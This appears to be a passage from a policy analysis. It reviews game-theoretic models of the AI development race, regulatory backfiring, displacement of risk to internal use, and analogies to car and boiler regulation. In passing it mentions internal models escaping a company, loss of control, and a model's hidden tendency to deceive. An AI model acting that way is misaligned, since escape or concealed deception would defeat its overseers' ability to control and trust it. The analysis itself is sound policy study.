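Slowing a developer down can also be a punishment. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, consider a short race in which safe developers can slow unsafe rivals, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but this slows the punisher too. Safe developers can instead speed up other safe developers by sharing knowledge or staff, which also slows the developer who shares.

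Punishment generally reduces unsafe behaviour where doing so raises welfare, even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. In the extreme case where punishment stops both developers, safe behaviour spreads throughout the range in which safety is collectively better. But where the risk is low, punishment that slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little also drives out unsafe behaviour that would have raised the average payoff.

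Rewards are usually weaker than sanctions, but they do not cause over-regulation. They are weaker because developers that accept rewards without giving any always do better than those that give them, so the givers remain rare. They do not cause over-regulation because, at low risk, unsafe developers still outcompete the safe ones that remain. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the level of risk is unknown and strong sanctions when it is known to be high, as with new aircraft and medical products. In doing so, they treat over-regulation and under-regulation as about equally bad. A regulator who feared an irreversible disaster more than a delayed benefit would presumably choose sanctions sooner.

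Another way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only broken promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a short race before which developers choose whether to pledge safety. The pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. Either the rival or an outside institution can punish a developer that breaks the pledge, but developers that refuse to pledge can act unsafely without penalty.

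Developers pledge mainly because those that have pledged act unsafely towards a rival that refuses, so refusing gives no advantage in speed. At a risk of 50 percent and *s* = 1.5, two developers that keep their pledge get 0.5 each, compared with 0.375 if they race unsafely. At a risk of 20 percent they do better without a pledge, so most refuse. Because developers decide whether to pledge based on the risk, the regulator doesn't have to know *p* or *s*. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the three arrangements. Unconditional sanctions and sanctions for broken pledges both reduce unsafe behaviour, but only unconditional sanctions cause over-regulation at low risk.

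The pledge system still needs effective punishment, because some developers promise safety and then cheat if punishment is weak. The sorting also serves only the developers' own interests, so they would refuse to pledge in a race that was profitable for them but dangerous for everyone else.

California's penalty for breaking a published safety framework is a looser version of this system. In the model, a pledge always commits a developer to full safety, whereas a large developer in California must publish a framework but decides much of what the framework promises.

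### Unequal developers

In the models so far, any developer can meet any other, and all have the same influence. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks where each races against and copies only its neighbours. If all developers have the same number of neighbours, the results barely change. If a few developers have very many neighbours and most have few, unsafe behaviour spreads much less in the short race, and sanctions are needed over a smaller range of risks.

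Hubs, the best-connected developers, tend to become safe, and others copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made a small number of hubs permanently safe, safety spread widely where it was collectively better, but other developers mostly kept taking risks where the risk was low. This suggests that a regulator could focus on the most influential companies. In a long race, however, making even one major hub safe usually made the whole population safe, including when this lowered the average payoff.

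These results depend on how the simulation measures success. A developer's score is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so a hub can outscore its neighbours simply by entering more races. Dividing the score by the number of neighbours largely removed the benefit. The networks also had about 1,000 members, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier AI models.

### What a regulator would have to know

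To avoid over-regulation in a short race without using pledges, a regulator has to know both the risk and the speed advantage. The limits given by the model's formulas vary considerably:

| Speed advantage *s* | Safety is collectively better above | Safety spreads unaided above (2 developers) | Safety spreads unaided above (5 developers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% | 94% |
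| 2 | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 97% |

For example, if a developer saves one month of a 12-month project by skipping outside tests, *s* is 12/11 and the lower limit is about 8 percent. By the model's standard, compulsory testing would be over-regulation if skipping tests carried a 5 percent risk, but not if the risk were 10 percent. Nobody can currently estimate the risk of a new model that precisely. If bystanders would lose nine times the prize, including their losses lowers the limit to 0.8 percent, and compulsory testing is justified at either risk.

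The assumption that developers copy success is also doubtful. Companies can't easily see how much a rival has gained from its safety policy, and a large enough disaster would end the race before anyone could learn from it. But part of the result holds without imitation. At *s* = 1.5, a developer that maximizes its expected payoff does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, as long as the risk is below 67 percent. Between 33 and 67 percent, the race is therefore an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Imitation matters only above 67 percent, where it is an equilibrium for both developers to be safe and also for both to be unsafe.

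Real people may not respond to risk as the models assume. In the regressions in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' choices depended on their rival's previous move, but the level of risk had no significant effect. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models focus on winner-takes-all races, although sharing safety tests or profits could make actual competition less extreme. If losers kept a substantial share of the market, developers would gain less by rushing, and a smaller penalty could be enough.

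## When the race moves to the stages before release

A penalty at release reduces what a developer gains by skipping release tests, but not what it gains by training faster or by running a new model in-house with few safeguards. Once skipping tests is no longer worthwhile, these earlier shortcuts may be the best remaining way to get ahead. Nobody has yet observed AI developers respond to a release rule this way, so the results below are theoretical.

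### A shortcut inside the company

In the illustrative game, a firm that skips release tests beats a careful rival 80 percent of the time, but if it wins, it has a 25 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize of 100. Suppose a firm can instead test its release properly but take an internal shortcut beforehand, such as letting a new model write and run research code with little supervision. This firm beats a careful rival 70 percent of the time and a firm that skips release tests 40 percent of the time. If it wins, the shortcut causes a disaster with probability *q*. For simplicity, a firm can take only one of the two risks.

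| A firm's own payoff | Rival is careful | Rival takes the shortcut | Rival skips release tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Takes the shortcut | 70(1 − *q*) | 50(1 − *q*) | 40(1 − *q*) |
| Skips release tests | 60 | 45 | 37.5 |

Without a rule, skipping release tests is always better than being careful. Against a careful rival, skipping them is also better than the shortcut if 60 is more than 70(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is above 1/7 (14.3 percent). Against the other two kinds of rival, the thresholds are lower, at 10 and 6.25 percent. So when *q* is above 1/7, both firms skip release tests whatever they expect of each other, and total risk is 25 percent.

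If a government enforces release testing perfectly, the bottom row and the right-hand column disappear. Against a careful rival, the shortcut is the better choice if 70(1 − *q*) is more than 50, so *q* must be below 2/7, or about 28.6 percent. Against a rival that takes the shortcut, it is the better choice if 50(1 − *q*) is more than 30, so *q* must be below 40 percent.

| Danger of the shortcut, *q* | What the firms do under the rule | Total risk, compared with 25% before |
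|---|---|---|
| 1/7 to 25% | Both take the shortcut | Falls to *q* |
| 25% to 2/7 | Both take the shortcut | Rises to *q* |
| 2/7 to 40% | Both are careful or both take the shortcut | Falls to zero or rises to *q* |
| Above 40% | Both are careful | Falls to zero |

At the 25 percent boundary, the shortcut is as dangerous as the untested release it replaces. Even below that boundary, the rule reduces risk by less than it seems to. When *q* is 15 percent, the rule removes the entire 25 percent risk from untested releases, but total risk falls by only 10 percentage points. When *q* is above 40 percent, the shortcut is so likely to destroy the prize that firms avoid it even without a rule.

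The rule can backfire only if the shortcut is fast enough. If a firm taking it beat a careful rival 60 percent of the time, firms would never take it at a *q* above 20 percent, and the rule would always reduce total risk. If the firm won 80 percent of the time, as a firm that skips tests does, both firms would take the shortcut at any *q* up to 37.5 percent, and might take it at a *q* as high as 60 percent.

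The game also assumes that only the winner's shortcut can cause a disaster. This suits a danger that begins at release, but an internal model can escape from a company that is losing the race. If each firm's shortcut could independently destroy the prize, whoever won, the boundaries for the firms' choices would all stay the same, because a rival's shortcut would reduce the payoff from each of a firm's options in the same proportion. But the total risk with two shortcuts would be 1 − (1 − *q*)², which is 26.5 percent when *q* is 1/7 and 49 percent when *q* is 2/7. The release rule would then increase total risk throughout the range between those two values of *q*.

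A penalty for the shortcut would prevent this. With release testing enforced and a *q* of 15 percent, a firm in the original game earns 9.5 more by taking the shortcut than by being careful if its rival is careful, and 12.5 more if its rival takes the shortcut. An expected fine above 12.5 would therefore make both firms careful, compared with the 17.5 needed to deter skipping release tests. But the regulator would have to detect the shortcut, which happens inside the company.

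### How much of the race comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three labs that choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. The labs make no release decision, so the model describes the part of the race that a release rule does not regulate. It covers AI's rise from the bottom to the top of the capability scale in the hazard formula.

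Each lab wants to survive. It also wants to arrive early, because it discounts later income by 0.25 percent a month, and to win a commercial prize worth half of the labs' combined value at the end. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5.

Suppose a one-month delay by all three labs would reduce the cumulative hazard by *V*. A lab that delays alone reduces it by only *V*/3. The delay lowers that lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent through discounting and by another 2.5 percent through its lower chance of winning the prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so *V* must be at least about 8.3 percent. If the labs decided together, a delay would not affect who won, so they would accept it if *V* were at least 0.25 percent.

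| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs race, but a lottery awards the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule sets one research share for all labs, at the level that maximizes their joint payoff. At a share of 0.06 percent, research has nearly stopped, and capability still advances mainly because the model assumes available computing power doubles every six months. The joint payoff excludes customer revenue and consumer benefits, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

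A safety requirement does much less without a limit on speed. Gan raises the share of computing power that each lab must spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent. Racing labs respond by taking computing power from their customers and putting the remaining 75 percent into capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1 percent.

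For the same reason, the White House Accord, under which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits, does not slow the race in this model. Each lab is still free to choose its research share, and a lab that speeds up gains as much as before. The audits could still reduce risk by making safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 66 percent. It would fall to 63 percent if the labs did not speed up in response. Turning the Accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would not change the incentive to speed up. The model does not include the audits, so it gives no estimate of how many dangerous projects they would catch.

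Restraint by one lab has a limited effect too. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow down from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Smaller cuts are about as effective in proportion to their size. Rivals may not slow down at all, since their response depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab keeps if it loses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more optimistic about a credible promise by one company, but firms in their model divide a fixed budget between speed and safety, whereas in this model the safety share stays the same.

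Open publication would work much better in theory. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so moving faster would not help any of them win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all three labs, so each would take into account all the danger it added. Gan finds that the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual publication falls short because labs publish late, keep some work private and inform foreign rivals. The model also treats catastrophe only as a loss of control, so it leaves out what criminals could do with the published findings.

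All of these numbers describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50 percent of their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize must reward speed if labs race this fast, not whether they do. For a period shorter than about 13 months or a probability of catastrophe below about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest produces that 50 percent share.

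At a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, awarding the prize by lottery would still reduce the risk to about 10 percent. Below the second limit, 11.8 percent, impatience and the harm that labs impose on one another are enough to make labs spend more than half of their computing power on research, even without a prize. Release rules that lower the value of arriving first would then do little to slow them down. The survey medians mentioned earlier are below this limit, though they are not directly comparable.

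### When firms race and when they keep pace with safety

The labs in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time, so each can make its own restraint depend on its rival's. As before, a disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above the rising safety threshold. The firms are pacing when both advance exactly as fast as the threshold, and racing when both develop at full speed.

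Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the equilibria arise. Suppose that the threshold rises at half of the firms' top speed, and that the rate of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold. Each year, a firm that races adds 50 percentage points to the growth of its own profits and subtracts 40 points from its rival's. Each firm's profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both pace.

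Racing therefore gives both firms an extra 5 points of growth. If the disaster rate is below 5 percent a year, they prefer racing to safety, and no equilibrium in the model keeps them pacing permanently. If a firm's rival races regardless, the firm gives up half of its own 50 points by slowing to the pace of the threshold, so it slows down only if the disaster rate is above 25 percent.

| Disaster rate above the threshold | Equilibrium |
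|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing |
| 5% to 25% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 25% | Pacing |

In general, the lower limit is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper limit is (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of the threshold as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* is what racing adds to a firm's own growth, and *β* is what it subtracts from the rival's growth. When the risk rises with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace the disaster rate with a constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.

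Between the limits, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing earns 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever should the other speed up. This threat works whenever both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing.

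Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier, because racing then offers less extra growth. If the threshold rose at nine-tenths of top speed, the limits in the example would fall to 1 and 5 percent. Starting early also helps, because a leader already far above the threshold would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up. It may do better to keep racing even if its rival is ready to pace.

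The firms in this model lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also bore some of society's losses. Liability could have this effect, as long as the firms survived to pay.

### Hidden models and slow news

Pacing depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up, but an unreleased model can stay hidden. Fudenberg and Koh study a variant of their model with a fixed lag before deployment, during which rivals can't see a new model. A firm can therefore race secretly for the length of the lag, and by the time its rival responds, the firm has a lasting lead.

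If the firms in the example above discount the future at 15 percent a year, the formula for this variant gives the longest lag at which they will still pace:

| Disaster rate above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 6% | 6 months |
| 8% | 17 months |
| 10% | 28 months |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

Racing is an equilibrium at every lag. A release rule that requires a six-month review adds six months to the lag, and at a disaster rate of 6 percent, pacing can't withstand more secrecy than that. The review would not lengthen the lag if it revealed the firms' internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside each company to reveal that progress before deployment. This presumably works only if the rival learns what the evaluators find or an authority acts on it.

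Information plays a similar role in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms stop for good and only development is dangerous. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a definite end. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the news travels slowly enough, both firms racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. In their numerical example, the average delay would have to exceed 15 units of time. The discount rate is 10 percent per unit, so a unit is most naturally a year, and hiding a stop for that long would require extraordinary secrecy. However, the example assumes a very dangerous technology, which makes stopping attractive.

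Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm fears that its rival may never be willing to stop, and news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive. With the same parameters, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9 percent. If each puts that chance at 50 percent, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most a 4.4 percent chance of racing forever.

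Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make matters worse unless it is fast enough. If each firm sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, it can be an equilibrium for willing firms to stop immediately when news takes more than about 28 months. When news takes between about seven and 28 months, each would rather keep going for a while to see whether the other has really stopped, so neither stops. When news takes less than about seven months, it becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first and rely on the other to follow.

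If danger continues after development stops, as it does when a company keeps using a dangerous model, a high level of risk no longer restrains the firms. Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm then compares its percentage gain in profit with the increase in danger divided by the sum of its discount rate and the danger it already faces. Suppose one more step in capability raises profits by 20 percent and the annual disaster rate by 4 percentage points, and the discount rate is 10 percent. If the current disaster rate is 2 percent, the ratio is 4/12, or 33 percent, which exceeds the 20 percent gain, so the firm stops. If the current rate is 30 percent, the ratio is 4/40, or 10 percent, and the firm continues because it has less left to lose. Allowing dangerous internal use to continue is therefore risky in itself and could also encourage further development.

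### What rivals should know about one another

Armstrong and his co-authors found that developers may take more risk when they know how capable their rivals are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this depends on how decisive a small lead is. Two states compete as in Armstrong's model, but the one with the higher score does not always win. It wins with probability

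1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead)),

where *m* measures decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, the stronger state wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, and 88 percent if *m* is 10.

When information about capabilities is public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, because cutting safety would probably not change the result, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is so decisive that even a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. In that case, the danger from close races outweighs the benefit from uneven ones.

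These states choose their safety level once, so they can't respond later to a rival that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can, which gives information a further benefit in the pacing model. Disclosing internal capabilities is therefore most promising when developers can still adjust to what they learn, and riskiest just before the end of a close race for a single prize.

Uncertainty can also drive a race that has no real opponent. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb, which the United States hurried to build partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

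In another version of the model, the loser's safety level also affects the risk of disaster. The more it matters compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state relies partly on the other's precautions. This is a reason to worry about displacement in particular, since even a developer that never releases a model can cause a disaster while training it or using it internally.

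### When a release rule also slows the earlier stages

Developers race in training and internal use largely because they want to reach the market first, so a release rule that makes arriving first less valuable can slow the stages it does not cover. In Gan's model, cutting the prize to a third lowers the labs' research share from 50 to about 8 percent and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Making the prize half as sensitive to a head start has the same effect. Making it twice as sensitive instead raises the probability of catastrophe to 81 percent.

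*Racing to Ruin* shows the same pattern in an example where two firms divide a market. If their shares do not depend on who is more capable, Fudenberg and Koh's formula and parameters imply a 22 percent probability of disaster before both firms stop. If a lead of one unit of capability wins 73 percent of the market, the firms may go more than three times as far, and the probability can reach 78 percent.

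A delay may not reduce the advantage of being first. In Gan's contest, the odds depend only on the difference between arrival dates. If the same held for release dates, a 90-day wait for everyone would not change any lab's odds. A regulator that reviewed applications in the order they arrived could intensify the race, because a developer that applied a week earlier might be approved months earlier. Fixed release dates, on which all approved models came out together, would remove small leads, but a developer about to miss one of these dates would have more reason to hurry.

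The illustrative game shows how much of the prize the second firm would need to keep. Suppose that a regulator enforces release testing and that *q* is 20 percent, so both firms take the internal shortcut. If the rule also guarantees the loser an amount *z* out of the 100, then:

- taking the shortcut against a careful rival pays 56 − 0.26*z*, which is less than 50 when *z* is above 23;
- being careful against a rival that takes the shortcut pays 30 + 0.26*z*, which is more than 40 when *z* is above 38.

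Total risk can therefore fall from 20 percent to zero if the loser keeps at least 23 percent of the prize, and it always does if the loser keeps more than 38 percent.

A regulator can also consider a developer's earlier conduct when deciding whether to allow a release. In the same game without prize-sharing, a developer facing a careful rival has an expected payoff of 56 if it takes the shortcut and 50 if it is careful. An 11 percent chance of losing its licence for taking the shortcut would be enough to deter it. The regulator would need inspectors who could see how the developer had used the model, or records that the developer could not easily falsify.

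None of this works if the developer wants the model mainly to build its successor. A release rule does not reduce the model's value for that work, and may even free computing power for it. The rule is most likely to slow the earlier stages when developers depend on sales to pay for further training, a head start in internal research is worth little without customers, and a rival that comes second can still earn a good return.

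## When the burden moves to other firms, products and countries

A release rule can shift danger to an earlier stage within the same company. It can also shift safety work from one company to another, keep older, exempt products in use for longer, or leave AI development to companies abroad. The evidence about shifts between companies comes from a game-theoretic model. Economists have measured the effect on older products in studies of cars and power plants. Most claims about other countries are predictions.

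### A developer and a specialist

Many AI products pass through two companies. A medical software firm, for example, may take a general-purpose model and adapt it to summarise physicians' notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, asks what happens if a safety rule applies to only one of the two. The paper first circulated in 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in July 2026. The game has four steps:

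1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer builds a model with a certain performance and safety, or stays out.
3. The specialist improves either or both and brings the product to market, or stays out.
4. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the final performance and safety.

If either company stays out, both earn nothing. Each company's cost rises with the square of what it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much. In the paper's main example, work on performance doesn't affect the cost of safety, so the safety decision can be worked out separately. Let *x* be the safety that the developer builds in and *y* the safety of the final product. If the companies split the revenue equally, their profits from safety are

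developer: *y*/2 − *x*²

specialist: *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)².

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety, whatever the developer has done. At that point, a little more safety would cost the specialist as much as it would earn. The developer also does best by contributing 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company earns about 0.19.

### Why a weak minimum can lower safety

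Now suppose the specialist must bring the product to at least 0.4, and the developer has no minimum. The product already exceeds this level, but the rule still changes what the developer loses by doing no safety work.

Without the rule, the product's safety would drop from 0.5 to 0.25 if the developer did nothing. The developer would save 0.0625 in costs but lose 0.125 in revenue. With the rule, the specialist has to raise safety to 0.4 if the developer does nothing, so the developer loses only 0.05 in revenue and still saves 0.0625. It therefore stops investing in safety. The specialist's profit falls to 0.04, but that is better than leaving the market. The final product's safety is 0.4, a fifth lower than with no rule.

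With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved, so it carries on as before. A minimum of exactly 0.5 leaves the product as safe as it was, but the specialist does all the work and earns nothing.

Letting the companies renegotiate their revenue shares doesn't solve the problem. In the paper's numerical case, the specialist's minimum is 0.49 and the companies choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. They give the developer about 88 percent of the revenue, each contributes 0.245, and the specialist just breaks even. The product's safety ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.5, a small loss caused by a rule meant to increase safety.

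*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* proves that some weak minimum for the specialist backfires whenever costs have this squared form, the companies share revenue, and both would invest in safety and performance without a rule. The last condition can fail if work on safety makes performance much more expensive. The harmful range is wider when the developer gets more of the revenue. In the safety-only example, it runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the developer gets 20 percent, and from about 0.30 to 0.5 if it gets 80 percent.

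A minimum can't backfire in this way if it is at or above the level the market would reach on its own. But regulators who start cautiously often write existing good practice into law, or set a standard slightly below it to catch the worst products. If either rule applied only to specialists, it would fall in the harmful range or at its edge.

### Stronger and better placed minimums

The paper's formulas give the following results for an equal split of revenue.

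| Developer's minimum | Specialist's minimum | Safety built in by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.40 | None | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

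A strong minimum for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. If the minimum were above 2, neither company would make the product. A minimum for the developer alone never makes the product less safe, because the specialist still adds its 0.25. Minimums for both companies can still leave the product less safe than no rule would if the developer's is low and the specialist's is weak.

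In the last row, the product is twice as safe as without a rule and both companies earn more. They could not have reached this result by agreement alone, because once the developer had built in 0.5, the specialist would do better to add 0.25 than the promised 0.5, cutting the developer's profit from 0.25 to 0.125. The developer would expect this and invest less, unless a rule made each company's promise credible to the other.

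The headline of Yildirim (2026), *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is therefore too broad, because the result concerns weak rules that fall wholly or mainly on the specialist. The EU AI Act places duties on both kinds of company, and the California and New York laws on frontier models apply to developers. The model is a better argument against proposals to regulate only the uses of AI than against any of these laws.

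### What the model leaves out

The model isolates one mechanism, and several factors it leaves out could weaken or strengthen that mechanism. Laufer acknowledges in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

The paper's most important omission is competition between developers. It assumes a single developer, so the specialist can't take its business elsewhere when the developer cuts back on safety. With several developers, a specialist that had to meet a standard would have a reason to choose the safest model, because that would leave the specialist less work to do. This could reduce the harm from a weak rule or even reverse it. But developers might compete on price or performance instead, and the paper leaves the question to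 future research.

The model also assumes that a specialist can replace whatever safety work the developer omits. This is plausible for wrong answers in a medical summary, which the specialist can test for and correct. It is much less plausible for a hidden tendency to deceive, and the specialist cannot prevent the theft of weights from the developer's servers. The paper notes that the specialist can also make an AI model less safe, because adapting it can undo some of its safeguards.

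Finally, customers in the model pay for safety. Real customers may well do so when they are at risk themselves, but they would pay little to prevent a disaster that mostly harmed other people. If customers paid nothing for a particular kind of safety, neither company would invest in it without a rule, so a rule could not reduce the investment. Weak rules are therefore most likely to backfire for ordinary product faults, and least likely to do so for the catastrophes that motivate most proposals to regulate the AI race.

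### Old cars and old boilers

Rules often apply only to new products because lawmakers find this cheaper than refitting old equipment and fairer to its owners. In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) also gives the political reason that existing companies benefit when their future competitors face higher costs. But owners then keep exempt equipment for longer.

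In theory, a company should run a machine until a year's maintenance costs as much as the machine earns in that year. Suppose that maintenance starts at zero and rises by $1,000 every year, and ignore interest. If a new machine costs $50,000, competition leads companies to replace their machines after 10 years. If a rule raises the price to $72,000, companies buy fewer new machines and each machine's output becomes more valuable, so companies keep their machines for 12 years.

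The delay can increase total pollution for a long time. Suppose an old machine emits 10 tonnes a year, a new one would emit 5 without the rule and 4 with it, and the rule delays replacement by two years. Over those two years, the old machine emits 10 tonnes more than an unregulated replacement would have. The rule then saves only one tonne a year, because new machines were going to be cleaner anyway, so it takes another 10 years to break even.

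The economist Howard Gruenspecht applied this reasoning to American cars in the early 1980s. Stricter standards for new cars tend to keep old ones in use longer, which is now called the Gruenspecht effect. Suppose an old car needs a $1,600 repair and would be worth $2,000 in working order or $500 as scrap. The repair would add only $1,500 to its value, so the owner scraps it. If new cars become more expensive, more buyers want used ones. Once the working car is worth $2,200, the owner repairs it instead. To find out whether the effect could be large enough to raise total emissions, Gruenspecht estimated from data how car sales and scrapping respond to prices.

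Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, provide a more recent estimate. Changes in the price of petrol affect the value of a used car that burns a lot of fuel more than that of an economical one. Jacobsen and van Benthem use these differences, with US data on used car registrations and prices, to estimate how owners' scrapping decisions respond to a car's value. When a used car's value rises by 10 percent, the rate at which owners scrap such cars falls by about 7 percent, for example from 100 cars in 1,000 a year to 93. When they use this estimate to simulate fuel economy standards, 13 to 16 percent of the expected fuel savings disappear because people keep old cars for longer.

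The lost fuel savings are calculated from the observed effect of prices on scrapping. Even with that loss, the standards would achieve at least 84 percent of the savings. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues find that pollution per mile from new American vehicles has fallen by more than 99 percent since standards began in 1967, and that the standards caused most of the fall. They consider the standards needlessly expensive, partly because these rules do not encourage owners to scrap old vehicles. In this case, displacement made the rules less efficient, but they still worked.

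Power plants are a harder case because they last for decades. New Source Review, a programme under the US Clean Air Act, requires costly equipment to reduce sulphur dioxide from new boilers but not from existing ones. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler*, assembled data on the states' own sulphur dioxide rules and found that this difference in treatment made exempt coal boilers less likely to retire. The study also covered how much companies ran the boilers and what the boilers emitted, according to the working-paper version, *Still your grandfather’s boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022).

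Total emissions depend both on how long old boilers keep running and on what companies would have built instead. A rule that extended the life of old boilers could still reduce pollution if it discouraged new coal boilers more than cleaner gas ones. Stavins concludes from the studies available in 2005 that rules for new equipment delay replacement and raise the cost of reducing pollution, but slow environmental progress only in some cases.

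### How far the comparison applies to AI

AI laws also treat old and new products differently. The EU, for example, gave models that were on sale before August 2025 two more years to comply. A company could respond by keeping an exempt model on the market and postponing its replacement.

Keeping an old AI model in use might have the opposite effect from keeping an old car, which is harmful because a new one would be cleaner. A new model may have better safeguards than its predecessor, but it is usually more capable too. If state hazard rises with capability, customers who stay with an older model for another year could lower the risk from public use. The effect depends on whether safeguards or dangerous capabilities have improved more, and on what the developer does with the new model in the meantime.

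The effect probably also wouldn't last as long. Stavins expects the most trouble from equipment that wears out and becomes obsolete slowly, such as power plants and buildings. Software doesn't wear out, but customers quickly abandon a model when a much better one appears. An exemption for old models therefore matters less than one for old boilers, unless the models' weights are published, because anyone can go on using those.

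A bigger difference is how harm adds up. If a rule covers cars that burn 85 percent of the fuel, the exempt cars can do only limited damage, but a single uncovered AI developer could cause a disaster however careful the others were. The measurements for cars and boilers are good evidence that people move to what a rule exempts, but the 13 to 16 percent figure can't be applied to the AI race.

### Products withheld from a country

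Companies have withheld AI products from places whose rules they dislike. In June 2024, Apple announced it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. A month after Apple's announcement, Meta said it would not offer the EU its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because regulation there was too unpredictable. When Meta published the models' weights that September, the licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

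The delays are documented, but the companies gave the reasons themselves while campaigning against the rules they blamed. Neither case involved a safety standard for frontier models. The cases show that a developer may prefer to skip a market when complying would be expensive or uncertain, but not that the rule moved dangerous activity elsewhere. Both companies kept developing the same products for other markets.

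How much such a delay improves safety depends on the danger. A hosted chatbot that gives harmful medical advice can't hurt people who have no access to it, so a country that keeps it out protects its residents. But a model that helps criminals attack computer networks can harm Europeans wherever it is hosted. And if its weights are public, a licence that excludes Europeans won't stop a European criminal from downloading them.

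A restriction can also affect people it wasn't meant for. In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic, on national security grounds, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Mythos and Fable 5. According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) describes the order as possibly illegal and predicts that consumers will suffer most from such controls. A few weeks after the order, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and then published the weights.

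Moonshot almost certainly began work on Kimi K3 before the order, so the order probably didn't prompt its development. The order may have sent some customers to other suppliers, but showing that would require figures on who switched and for how long.

### Developers outside the rule

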